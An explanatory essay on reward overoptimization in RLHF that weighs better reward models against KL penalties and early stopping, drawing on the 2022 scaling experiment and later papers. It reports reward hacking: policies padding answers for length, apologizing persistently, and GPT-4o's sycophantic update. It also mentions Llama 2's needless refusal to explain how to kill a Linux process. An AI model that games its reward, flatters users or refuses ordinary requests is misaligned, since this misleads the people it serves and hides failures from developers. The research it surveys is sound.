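# Better reward models or more conservative optimization: where to put effort against reward overoptimization

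## Reward models, optimizers and the failure both are meant to prevent

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next word across a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on example answers. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and an automatic procedure scores them. An algorithm then changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score only approximates what people want, so an algorithm that pushes hard towards high scores will also reach answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality overoptimization, and they disagree about whether to focus on the score or the algorithm.

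### The training loop

Each pass through the loop starts with a prompt, such as "Explain why the sky is blue." The language model generates a response. It is called the *policy* because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. A second network, the *reward model*, takes the prompt and response and outputs a single number, the reward. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses with better-than-expected rewards more probable and the others less so. The loop repeats with new prompts.

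*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of this loop that produced InstructGPT, OpenAI's fine-tuned variant of GPT-3. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 33,000 for the reward model, which was trained on human rankings of responses. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. People cannot grade every response that training generates, so the reward model, a network fitted to a sample of their judgements, grades them instead. The optimizer was proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

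In classical reinforcement learning, the reward comes with the problem, like the score in a video game. In *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training, Lambert points out that RLHF developers instead construct the reward function themselves and can change it. This makes improving the reward an option.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The raw material is a set of comparisons. A labeler sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians have had since 1952. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the formula sets the probability that a labeler picks A at

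P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives A a probability of about 0.82. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the labeler's choice, so it is 0.20 if the labeler picked A and 1.70 if the labeler picked B. Minimizing that loss over the dataset raises the scores of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

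The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82, so a reward of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. They also had each labeler rank four to nine responses to a prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

A reward model is usually a language model whose final, word-predicting layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Its errors come partly from disagreement among labelers, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time in the InstructGPT project. The comparisons also contain patterns that nobody intended to teach, and they cover only some of the responses a policy could write. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons used responses from the supervised model, with a smaller share from policies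 already trained by PPO, so the data provided comparatively little information about the text that a heavily optimized policy produces.

### The objective and its optimum

Nothing in the reward itself keeps the policy near responses of the kind that labelers judged. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drift. For prompts x and responses y, training maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

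Here π is the policy and π_ref is the *reference policy*, normally the supervised model from which training started. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. The coefficient β scales the penalty. If the policy is four times as likely as the reference to give some response, the log ratio is 1.39 nats (natural-log units), and at β = 0.05 the penalty lowers that response's reward by about 0.07.

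Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy within the range of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. They also set out the exact solution to the objective:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Its probability for each response is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x), the sum of those products over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert calls this the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10*. It stays close to the reference when β is large and concentrates on the highest-scoring responses when β is small, but a response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero.

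A hypothetical example with three possible responses shows how much depends on β. Response A is short and adequate, B is accurate and clear, and C is long, padded and worthless. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C the highest score.

| | True quality | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum, β = 2 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 60% | 47% | 8% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 39% | 50% | 38% |
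| C | 0 | 4 | 1% | 3% | 54% |
| Average reward | | | 1.42 | 1.60 | 2.99 |
| Average true quality | | | 1.38 | 1.46 | 0.85 |

At β = 0.5 the three products are 0.60 × exp(2) = 4.4, 0.39 × exp(4) = 21.3 and 0.01 × exp(8) = 29.8. They sum to 55.5, so C, which the reference policy produced once in a hundred attempts, now makes up 54% of the output. The milder setting slightly improves both average reward and true quality. At β = 0.5 the average reward more than doubles, but true quality drops well below its starting point.

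Real training runs approach this optimum step by step and may stop short of it. Rafailov and colleagues also developed direct preference optimization (DPO), which avoids the loop. DPO rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities. Because the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, Z(x) cancels, and developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The DPO loss still includes the coefficient β, which controls how far the policy moves from the reference.

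A developer can also optimize against a reward model without changing the policy. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the invented case, it selects C whenever C is among the n responses, which happens about 4% of the time with n = 4 and about 47% with n = 64. Raising n therefore has much the same effect as lowering β.

### Overoptimization

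*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, gave the name *overoptimization* to what happens when too much optimization against a reward model eventually harms the true objective. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it more strictly as the regime in which raising the proxy reward, the score that training maximizes, lowers the true reward. Under either definition, overoptimization is a stage of training that typically follows a stage of real improvement, and Gao and his co-authors measured both the rise and the fall. Many papers use *reward hacking* interchangeably with overoptimization, but it is more useful as a name for behaviour that earns the proxy reward without delivering what the reward was supposed to measure.

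Length is the standard example. People who compare two answers often favour the longer one because it seems more thorough, and sometimes it is. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three preference datasets, drawn from human labels, website upvotes and synthetic comparisons, and found a slight preference for longer responses in all three. A reward model trained on such data can lower its loss by rewarding length itself. Reinforcement learning then makes long answers more likely, perhaps adding useful detail at first and padding later, because both raise the score. A developer who watches only the reward curve will see steady improvement even as the model adds padding.

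The same pattern occurs with features other than length. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model came to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy apologized persistently until the training run collapsed. The pattern has also occurred in a deployed model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI shipped an update that made GPT-4o endorse nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, which draws on OpenAI's account, a reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the primary rewards during training, while the offline benchmarks looked good.

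Overoptimization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. As Lambert explains in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, an overoptimized policy can score well on fresh prompts too. The reward model has failed as a measure of quality, so using it to test the policy on held-out prompts will not expose the problem.

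### Two places to intervene

A developer can change two quantities in the optimum formula, the reward r and the coefficient β. In the invented case, the reward model overrates C by 4 points, which multiplies C's weight by exp(4/β), or nearly 3,000 at β = 0.5. Raising β to 2 cuts this factor to about 7, as does keeping β at 0.5 and shrinking the error to 1 point. But raising β also weakens the correct preference for B over A, and true quality reaches only 1.46. With the smaller error, B makes up 83% of the output and true quality reaches 1.82. However, a developer must find the error to shrink it, while raising β does not require knowing which response the reward model has got wrong.

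Developers can improve the reward by collecting more or cleaner comparisons, balancing the data so that length no longer predicts the winner, or training larger reward models. They can also gather new comparisons on the current policy's responses so that the reward model stays accurate on them. Some developers average the scores, or the parameters, of several reward models to reduce the effect of any one model's quirks. Where the task allows it, improving the reward can also mean replacing the learned model with a check, such as a test suite for code.

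Work on the optimizer starts with the KL penalty. Developers can also stop training early, keep n small in best-of-n sampling, or clip the updates, as PPO does. Clipping limits how far one update moves the policy from the version that generated the samples, but not how far many updates can move it from the reference policy, so it cannot simply replace the KL penalty.

*Pessimism* draws on both kinds of work. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, define it as assigning a lower effective reward when the reward model is uncertain. The usual way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models, whose scores for the same response may differ. Suppose four of them give a response 4 points and a fifth gives it 0. The plain average is 3.2. A worst-case rule takes the minimum, 0. A variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance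 from the average. The variance here is also 3.2, so a multiple of one half gives 1.6. Hahami and colleagues derive the multiple as 1/(2β), assuming that the uncertainty follows a normal distribution and that a single β controls both caution about the reward and drift from the reference policy, so a multiple of one half corresponds to β = 1.

*PIRA* (2025), a paper on reward model training, classifies ensembles as a way to make reward models more robust. That is fair when the ensemble simply averages the models' scores. When disagreement lowers the score, though, the penalty steers the policy away from responses the reward models disagree on, so pessimism in this sense is a conservative method. It misses errors that the models share. If all five models have a bias toward long answers, for example, they will not disagree about them, and there will be no uncertainty to penalize.

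Conservative optimization also has drawbacks. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), which deals with image generators trained in a similar way, notes that a heavy KL penalty can slow improvement in true performance as well as in the proxy, and that early stopping may leave a policy under-trained. A better reward model lets a developer loosen these constraints somewhat. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a KL coefficient β of 0.05 for most runs but reduced it to 0.0325 for its larger reward models, in line with earlier evidence that better reward models are harder to overoptimize.

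Hardly anyone proposes doing without either better reward models or conservative optimization, so the dispute is over where to put additional labels, compute and research time. Those who favour better reward models argue that restraining the optimizer when the reward is wrong only slows the harm and gives up real gains. Their opponents reply that every learned reward has errors, that optimization tends to exploit them, and that limits on the optimizer work even against errors nobody has identified. Lambert, for example, regards overoptimization as unavoidable as long as the reward is a learned model. A third group thinks checkable rewards make the choice unnecessary for many tasks. All three groups also have to deal with policies that keep getting stronger. A more capable policy can produce responses unlike anything in the preference data, and it may need to move further from its reference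 to be useful, so a reward model or a value of β that was adequate for one generation may not be adequate for the next.

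## The 2022 scaling experiment that both sides cite

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of a policy's responses throughout training, and collecting that many human judgements is very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton, all at OpenAI, used a large reward model in place of human labelers. Their results are encouraging for work on better reward models, but one finding casts doubt on relying on the KL penalty, though it is the result they trusted least.

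### A reward model in place of people

The experiment treated the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the ground truth and called it the *gold* reward model. Gao and his co-authors used it to label 100,000 synthetic comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They set aside 10% for validation and used the rest to train *proxy* reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model, which was not used in the optimization.

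Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion. The team optimized the policy with either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and set the KL penalty to zero except in the runs that tested the penalty. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero.

One example in the paper's appendix is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, best-of-n sampling against a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, and with n = 30,000 the gold score recovered to 0.55. The paper's smooth curves average over many prompts.

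### The two formulas

Gao and his co-authors plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. In PPO runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. For best-of-n, they calculated KL from the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats at n = 60,000.

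They fitted a different formula to each method:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·ln d)

The coefficient a mainly determines how fast gold reward rises at first, and b determines how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. Both coefficients differ between the two methods. They appear as α and β in the paper, where β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

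The RL peak follows from setting the slope of the curve to zero:

a − b·ln d − b = 0, so ln d = a/b − 1 and d = exp(a/b − 1)

At that point a − b·ln d equals b, so the peak height is b·d. The values below are illustrative and do not come from the paper's fits.

| RL curve with a = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| KL at the peak, in nats | 7.4 | 20.1 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.36 | 1.79 |
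| d at which gold reward is back to zero | 7.4 | 12.2 |

Cutting b by a fifth raises the peak by about a third and lets the policy go 2.7 times as far in KL before gold reward starts to fall. Best-of-n is less sensitive. Its curve peaks at d = a/(2b) with a height of a²/(4b), so the same cut raises both by a quarter. (A figure caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak.)

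Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The RL formula has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, and they thought it probably fails near there, but a variant with a finite slope extrapolated substantially worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later tested the RL formula on DPO and similar methods, measuring quality by GPT-4-judged win rates. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, fit about as well. That quality rises and then falls is therefore better established than the logarithm in the RL formula. The original paper is the safer source for that formula, since some secondary pages, such as AgentWiki's, print the best-of-n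 formula for both methods.

### What a better reward model bought

In the RL runs, Gao and his co-authors could use the same value of a for every reward model size, so the benefit of size appeared only in b, which fell smoothly as the parameter count rose. They attribute most of b to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where a pattern such as "longer is better" stops being true. On this reading, a lower b means that the reward model is more accurate on unfamiliar responses. Independent, normally distributed noise in the scores could not explain the downturn, since it would only slow the rise in gold reward.

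Supporters of better reward models cite this result because the peak's position depends exponentially on a/b, so a modest reduction in b lets the optimizer go much further before reaching it. The trend is also regular enough to predict the benefit before training the larger model. Supporters of conservative optimization can answer that the formula has a peak for every positive b. In his lecture, Lambert says that larger proxies turn over "later and more gently", which means that a developer still has to stop optimizing at some point.

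More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons brought it to 0.655. Above the threshold, more comparisons meant higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but the team found no simple rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data.

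In September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposed that peak gold reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data adds slightly less than the one before. Its experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the proposed curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Growth proportional to the number of comparisons explained only 57%.

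The accompanying theory also implies that the KL a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller allowance wastes information in the reward model and a larger one risks overoptimization. If this is right, developers need to consider how much preference data the reward model was trained on when they set a KL limit. However, the evidence comes from best-of-n sampling and from reweighting samples of a fixed policy, so the rule still needs to be tested in actual policy training.

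### What the KL penalty did

One result weakens the case for conservative optimization. Gao and his co-authors compared PPO runs that differed only in the strength of the KL penalty, with a policy and proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL. But when they plotted gold reward against KL, the curves for different penalties overlapped, so a policy at a given KL had the same gold reward with or without a penalty. They described the penalty's effect on gold reward as "akin to early stopping".

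The proxy reward, by contrast, was higher at a given KL for policies trained with the penalty. The penalty favors reward gains that require little additional KL, and the optimizer found some, but they raised the proxy score without raising the gold score. The penalty therefore widened the gap between the two scores, which is why the team left it out of every other run.

To someone who would rather work on the reward model, this suggests that a KL penalty achieves nothing a developer couldn't get by ending the run sooner. But ending the run sooner is also a form of conservative optimization, so the result is far from a case against it. Because gold reward rises and then falls, either limit prevents real losses if it takes effect near the peak. However, a developer can't learn where the peak is from β or a stopping rule.

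The runs without a KL penalty were still restrained, because PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's drift from its starting point. The experiment therefore compared PPO's built-in restraint alone with that restraint plus a KL penalty. Gao and his co-authors noted that the built-in restraint appeared to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

### Whether "early stopping" is the right description

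Gao, posting as leogao, summarized the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, where a reader asked whether anyone had quantified the comparison between the KL penalty and early stopping. The reply was that the gold curves overlapped, so early stopping alone could reach any combination of KL and gold reward that the penalty could, but that this result was sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). The team was also less confident in it than in the rest of the paper. The reader then asked how far apart a penalized policy and an early-stopped one were at the same KL, which would show whether they had learned similar things. The team did not have that measurement to hand.

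Another reader, in the fuller copy of leogao's thread, argued that two policies with the same KL and gold reward but different proxy rewards must be different policies that happen to get the same gold score. This reader also argued that the equivalence should stop holding as reward models improve, because a proxy that closely matched the gold model would turn extra proxy reward into extra gold reward, making the penalty worthwhile. One guess in reply was that penalized runs need many more steps to reach the same KL, and that those steps might add exploitation of the proxy that would disappear once the reward model was good enough.

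*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise infers from the proxy scores that penalized training produces a different policy. It adds that stopping at a chosen KL is an implicit form of KL regularization, so the two methods differ less than they first appear to. The objection about different policies seems correct, which makes "early stopping" a misleading description of what the policy learned, though a fair one of how gold reward related to KL in this experiment.

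Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives nearly the opposite advice. According to the book, a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though training may take more steps to get there. In the 2022 runs, the penalty left gold reward at a given KL unchanged and widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Both could be true under different conditions. In leogao's forum thread, the team answered a question about hyperparameter sensitivity by reporting that some settings did not produce the early-stopping behaviour, while other environments did reproduce it. The 2022 result is therefore a reason to check what a KL penalty achieves in a particular training run, but it is too fragile to justify dropping the penalty everywhere.

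### KL as a measure of optimization

The horizontal axis of these plots is KL, but PPO used far more KL than best-of-n did for a similar amount of optimization, around ten times as much by Lambert's estimate. When Gao and his co-authors plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak. They concluded that KL is a useful measure within one method but should not be used to compare methods. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal and add little KL. A KL limit tuned for best-of-n would therefore be a poor guide to PPO.

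*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives a related reason to doubt KL limits within reinforcement learning. It compared KL penalties of various strengths with a method that models which responses the reward model's training data covers. With the KL penalty, gold reward kept rising only while the policy stayed close to its starting point. The coverage-based method avoided overoptimization at larger KL distances. This suggests that overoptimization depends on whether the reward model can still score the responses accurately, and that distance from the starting policy is only a rough proxy for this.

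### Larger policies and repeated retraining

Gao and his co-authors optimized 1.2-billion- and 6-billion-parameter policies against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. This is mildly reassuring about stronger policies, which one might expect to exploit a reward model faster. But the experiment compared only two sizes, a factor of five apart, and the team said that a closer study might find trends they had missed.

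The paper also estimates the benefit of retraining the reward model during the run, on fresh comparisons between the current policy's responses. Suppose a developer splits a total distance d into k rounds of length d/k and trains a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same in every round, and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

k · (d/k) · (a − b·ln(d/k)) = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

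Retraining thus adds b·d·ln k, which offsets the damage that b represents and leaves a unchanged. With the illustrative values a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 2.7, gold reward rises from 1.36 with one reward model to 3.24 with four. The second figure is probably too high, because splitting the distance makes each round shorter and the formula is least reliable near d = 0. The formula implies that gains from retraining grow without limit, but Gao and his co-authors expected it to break down below some minimum distance.

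Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of retraining with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. For most methods the gains tailed off after three rounds, and every design still showed a small amount of overoptimization after four.

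A ln k term would predict diminishing returns, since going from one round to two adds 0.69·b·d and going from three to four adds only 0.29·b·d. The match is loose, though, because the reward models became more robust over the rounds, so b probably did not stay constant. Some versions of the experiment also restarted the policy from the supervised model each time, so the distances did not accumulate across rounds. Retraining is also hard to assign to one side of the dispute. It puts effort into the reward model, but the gain the formula predicts comes from letting the policy move only a short way before each new reward model arrives.

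### A gold model is not a person

No human judged any response in the 2022 experiment, so a policy could score higher on the gold model and still get worse by human standards. For the riddle about holes and water, the answer selected at n = 30,000 described a pothole as a structural vulnerability that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave "A sponge", which most people would choose.

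leogao's thread separates three gaps that a real project faces. A reward model is less reliable on responses unlike its training data, it fits even that data imperfectly, and the data may fail to capture what people want because labelers reward answers that merely look good. The experiment covers the first two and leaves out the third entirely. The forum summary of the paper suggests that the third may contain most of the difficulty. A larger proxy trained on the same flawed judgements would not close it. A KL limit would not correct the judgements either, though it would restrict how far a policy could go in exploiting them.

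Gao and his co-authors mostly used default PPO settings and warned that other settings might show different trends. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They cautioned that once policies can do that, the scaling laws may break down, along with any estimate of how far it is safe to optimize.

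## The case for spending effort on the reward model

People who would put most effort into the reward model argue that even a perfectly chosen KL penalty or stopping point can at best bring the policy to the peak of the gold-reward curve. In the 2022 experiment, a larger reward model raised the fitted peak, while a stronger KL penalty did not.

### The ceiling

The three-response example from the first section, in which the reward model overrates the worthless response C, shows how little tuning β can achieve. The best average true quality at any β is 1.48, at a β of about 1.3. The reference policy already had 1.38, and a policy that always wrote B would have 2, so the best β captures about a sixth of the possible improvement. If a developer cuts C's score from 4 points to 1, B has the highest reward, and true quality keeps rising towards 2 as β falls.

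This argument holds against restraints that limit only distance. Pessimism changes the effective reward of individual responses, so it can raise the ceiling if an ensemble's estimates differ for C. But it relies on information about where the reward is unreliable, and using that information is arguably work on the reward.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that training the reward model raised the ceiling, as predicted. The policy's peak gold rating was 476 Elo with an off-the-shelf 4-billion-parameter language-model judge and 961 Elo with the same judge after training. Elo ratings are derived from head-to-head comparisons.

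### What a penalty on distance costs

The KL penalty depends on how much more likely a response has become, whether or not the change is an improvement. At β = 0.05, a response that training raises from 1% to 50% loses about 0.2 points of reward. This loss is the same for a correct proof that the reference policy seldom found and a needless apology that the reward model overrates, so a penalty strong enough to hold back the apology also makes the proof less likely.

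A given β also does not always impose the same amount of caution. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies at the same β. A developer who replaces one with the other has to tune β again.

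*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of reasoning models, describes a team that put effort into the reward model and removed the KL penalty. The team trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on 82,000 comparisons and ran about 800 steps of GRPO, a relative of PPO that generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 71.7 to 89.9 on ArenaHard, where a language model grades responses to open-ended prompts, and from 59.6 to 70.3 on LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems. It improved there even though this stage of training used no coding prompts.

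The same stage cut the model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, from 66.3 to 45.5. *Nemotron-Cascade* attributes the loss mainly to overlap between the training and test prompts, and adds that the reward model favoured qualities that can conflict with strict instructions. The team removed the KL penalty but still restricted training to prompts from the reward model's own training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. Without a matching run that kept the penalty, nobody can say how much of the gain came from removing it.

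### Errors that a developer can find

Many reward errors follow patterns that developers can look for. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for sycophancy, the tendency to favour agreement with the user. It used only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest before the user suggested a different one. All five models showed statistically significant sycophancy, but the four newer models showed much less of it than the oldest.

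*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures the bias on prompts that contain a misconception, by comparing the average rewards for agreeing with the user and for correcting them. Agreement scored higher on a significant share of these prompts. A developer can run this check before training any policy. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) offers a repair, a debiased reward model that was better at resisting flattering but wrong answers, though this result concerns the reward model's accuracy and not a policy trained on it.

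Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, tried to reduce noise in the labels of HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They asked GPT-4 four times which response in each pair was better. They kept a pair if at least three of the four answers agreed and discarded it as vague if the answers split evenly. They also removed pairs with identical or empty responses, and pairs in which the preferred response was toxic.

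These filters removed less than 5% of about 76,000 training pairs. But in about 21,000 pairs, or 27%, GPT-4 preferred the response originally labeled as worse. Not all of these labels are mistakes. Labelers in the InstructGPT project disagreed with one another about as often, so many of the pairs may reflect differences in taste. Relabeling them replaces human preferences with GPT-4's.

Policies trained by DPO on the cleaned data scored higher. On a mixed test set, the average rose from −9.3 to −9.0 for LLaMA-7B and from −10.1 to −9.4 for Pythia-2.8B. The scores came from Starling-34B, another reward model, which may share some of GPT-4's preferences. The paper reports no human comparison of these policies.

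In a separate experiment in the paper, Liu and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with PPO against each of four reward models of about the same size, using identical settings each time. Human judges then compared each resulting policy's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Reward model | Accuracy on cleaned test set | Policy's response won | Policy's response lost |
|---|---|---|---|
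| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 51% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 58% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 80% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 80% | 2% |

The order is what advocates of better reward models would expect. But Beaver-7B did worse than chance on the test set, so comparing it with Starling-7B is weak evidence about the value of improving a reward model that already works. Ziya-7B and Pythia-6.9B differ by less than two points in accuracy but by 22 points in wins, so something besides accuracy must have mattered. Average reward during training was highest with Beaver-7B and lowest with Starling-7B because each reward model has its own scale, so the reward curves were no help in choosing between the policies.

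*RLHF roundup*, a 2024 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, makes a related case for data. In its summary of *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, the post attributes a gain of 2.9 points to better preference data and 1.2 to the switch from DPO to PPO. However, a much larger reward model brought no reliable improvement.

### Objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), call the gap between a good reward model and a good policy *objective mismatch*. Developers train the reward model to agree with human comparisons, train the policy to earn reward, and then evaluate the policy with benchmarks or user preferences. These are three different objectives, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict its environment and plans with those predictions. In that setting,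 the most accurate predictor does not always lead to the best plans.

This position paper reports no experiments, but it points to specific weaknesses. Reward models typically reached at most 60–75% accuracy on held-out comparisons, and researchers did not know the highest accuracy that the data allowed. Developers also tended to treat rising reward as proof of improvement. They spent extra compute searching for stable runs in which reward kept rising, which made a mismatch more likely. One symptom was that Llama 2's chat model refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process.

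DPO only partly avoids the problem. It trains the reward and the policy together, so the two can't be mismatched, but a developer must still choose the preference data and the evaluation. Most of the remedies Lambert and Calandra propose concern the reward. They want researchers to test reward models for consistency, calibration and resistance to attack, and to study why some preference datasets work better than others. They also call for new optimizers. Their analysis implies that a new reward model should be judged by the policy trained on it, since a benchmark for reward models covers only one of the three objectives.

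### Gains in the trained policy

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a method called POLAR in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They first train a reward model to tell whether two responses came from the same language model. This stage needs no human labels, so it can use far more data. They then fine-tune the reward model on human rankings. During reinforcement learning, it gives the policy's response a higher score the more closely it matches a reference answer.

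The POLAR paper used PPO to train four policies under a range of reward models and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 47.4 before this training. The best conventional reward model, with 72 billion parameters, raised that to 49.6, and the 7-billion-parameter POLAR model raised it to 56.3. A poor reward model could make a policy worse at some tasks. Under one conventional 7-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1-8B improved on general tasks, but its coding score fell from 70.7 to 59.2.

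The reference answers gave POLAR an advantage, because the conventional reward models were not given them during training. Dou and colleagues therefore fine-tuned policies directly on the same answers. InternLM3-8B scored 56.4 after this fine-tuning, about where it started, compared with 63.2 after training with POLAR. They also rebuilt the reward model in stages. The policy scored 59.7 with a conventional version trained on the same human rankings and 60.8 once reference answers were added, and label-free pretraining added the remaining 2.4 points. This is good evidence that a better reward can improve a policy when the starting point and the optimizer stay the same, although part of the gain depends on having a good answer to compare with.

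*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also held the policy fixed. One reward model learned from written human feedback and the other only from which response won. After 100 steps of GRPO, the policy trained with the outcome-only model won 39% of head-to-head comparisons, averaged over four language-model judges. The policy trained with the written-feedback model wrote shorter responses, so its lead can't be explained by judges preferring longer ones.

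These gains may level off. In the PPO experiments of *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results dropped significantly when the reward model was built on a different base model than the policy or trained on different prompts. Once a reward model is decent, its fit with the policy may deserve more attention than its benchmark score.

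### The GPT-4o rollback

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how a reward can go wrong in a large commercial project. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of these changes added a reward based on users' ratings.

OpenAI initially judged that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. This assessment is more cautious than Lambert's summary. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Two days after completing the rollout, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt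 (the standing instructions the model receives) that night and began a full rollback the next day.

Several checks failed to stop the launch. None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Such tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to training, so a bias in the ratings could raise both the reward and the test result. Some expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and launched the model. It later called that decision wrong.

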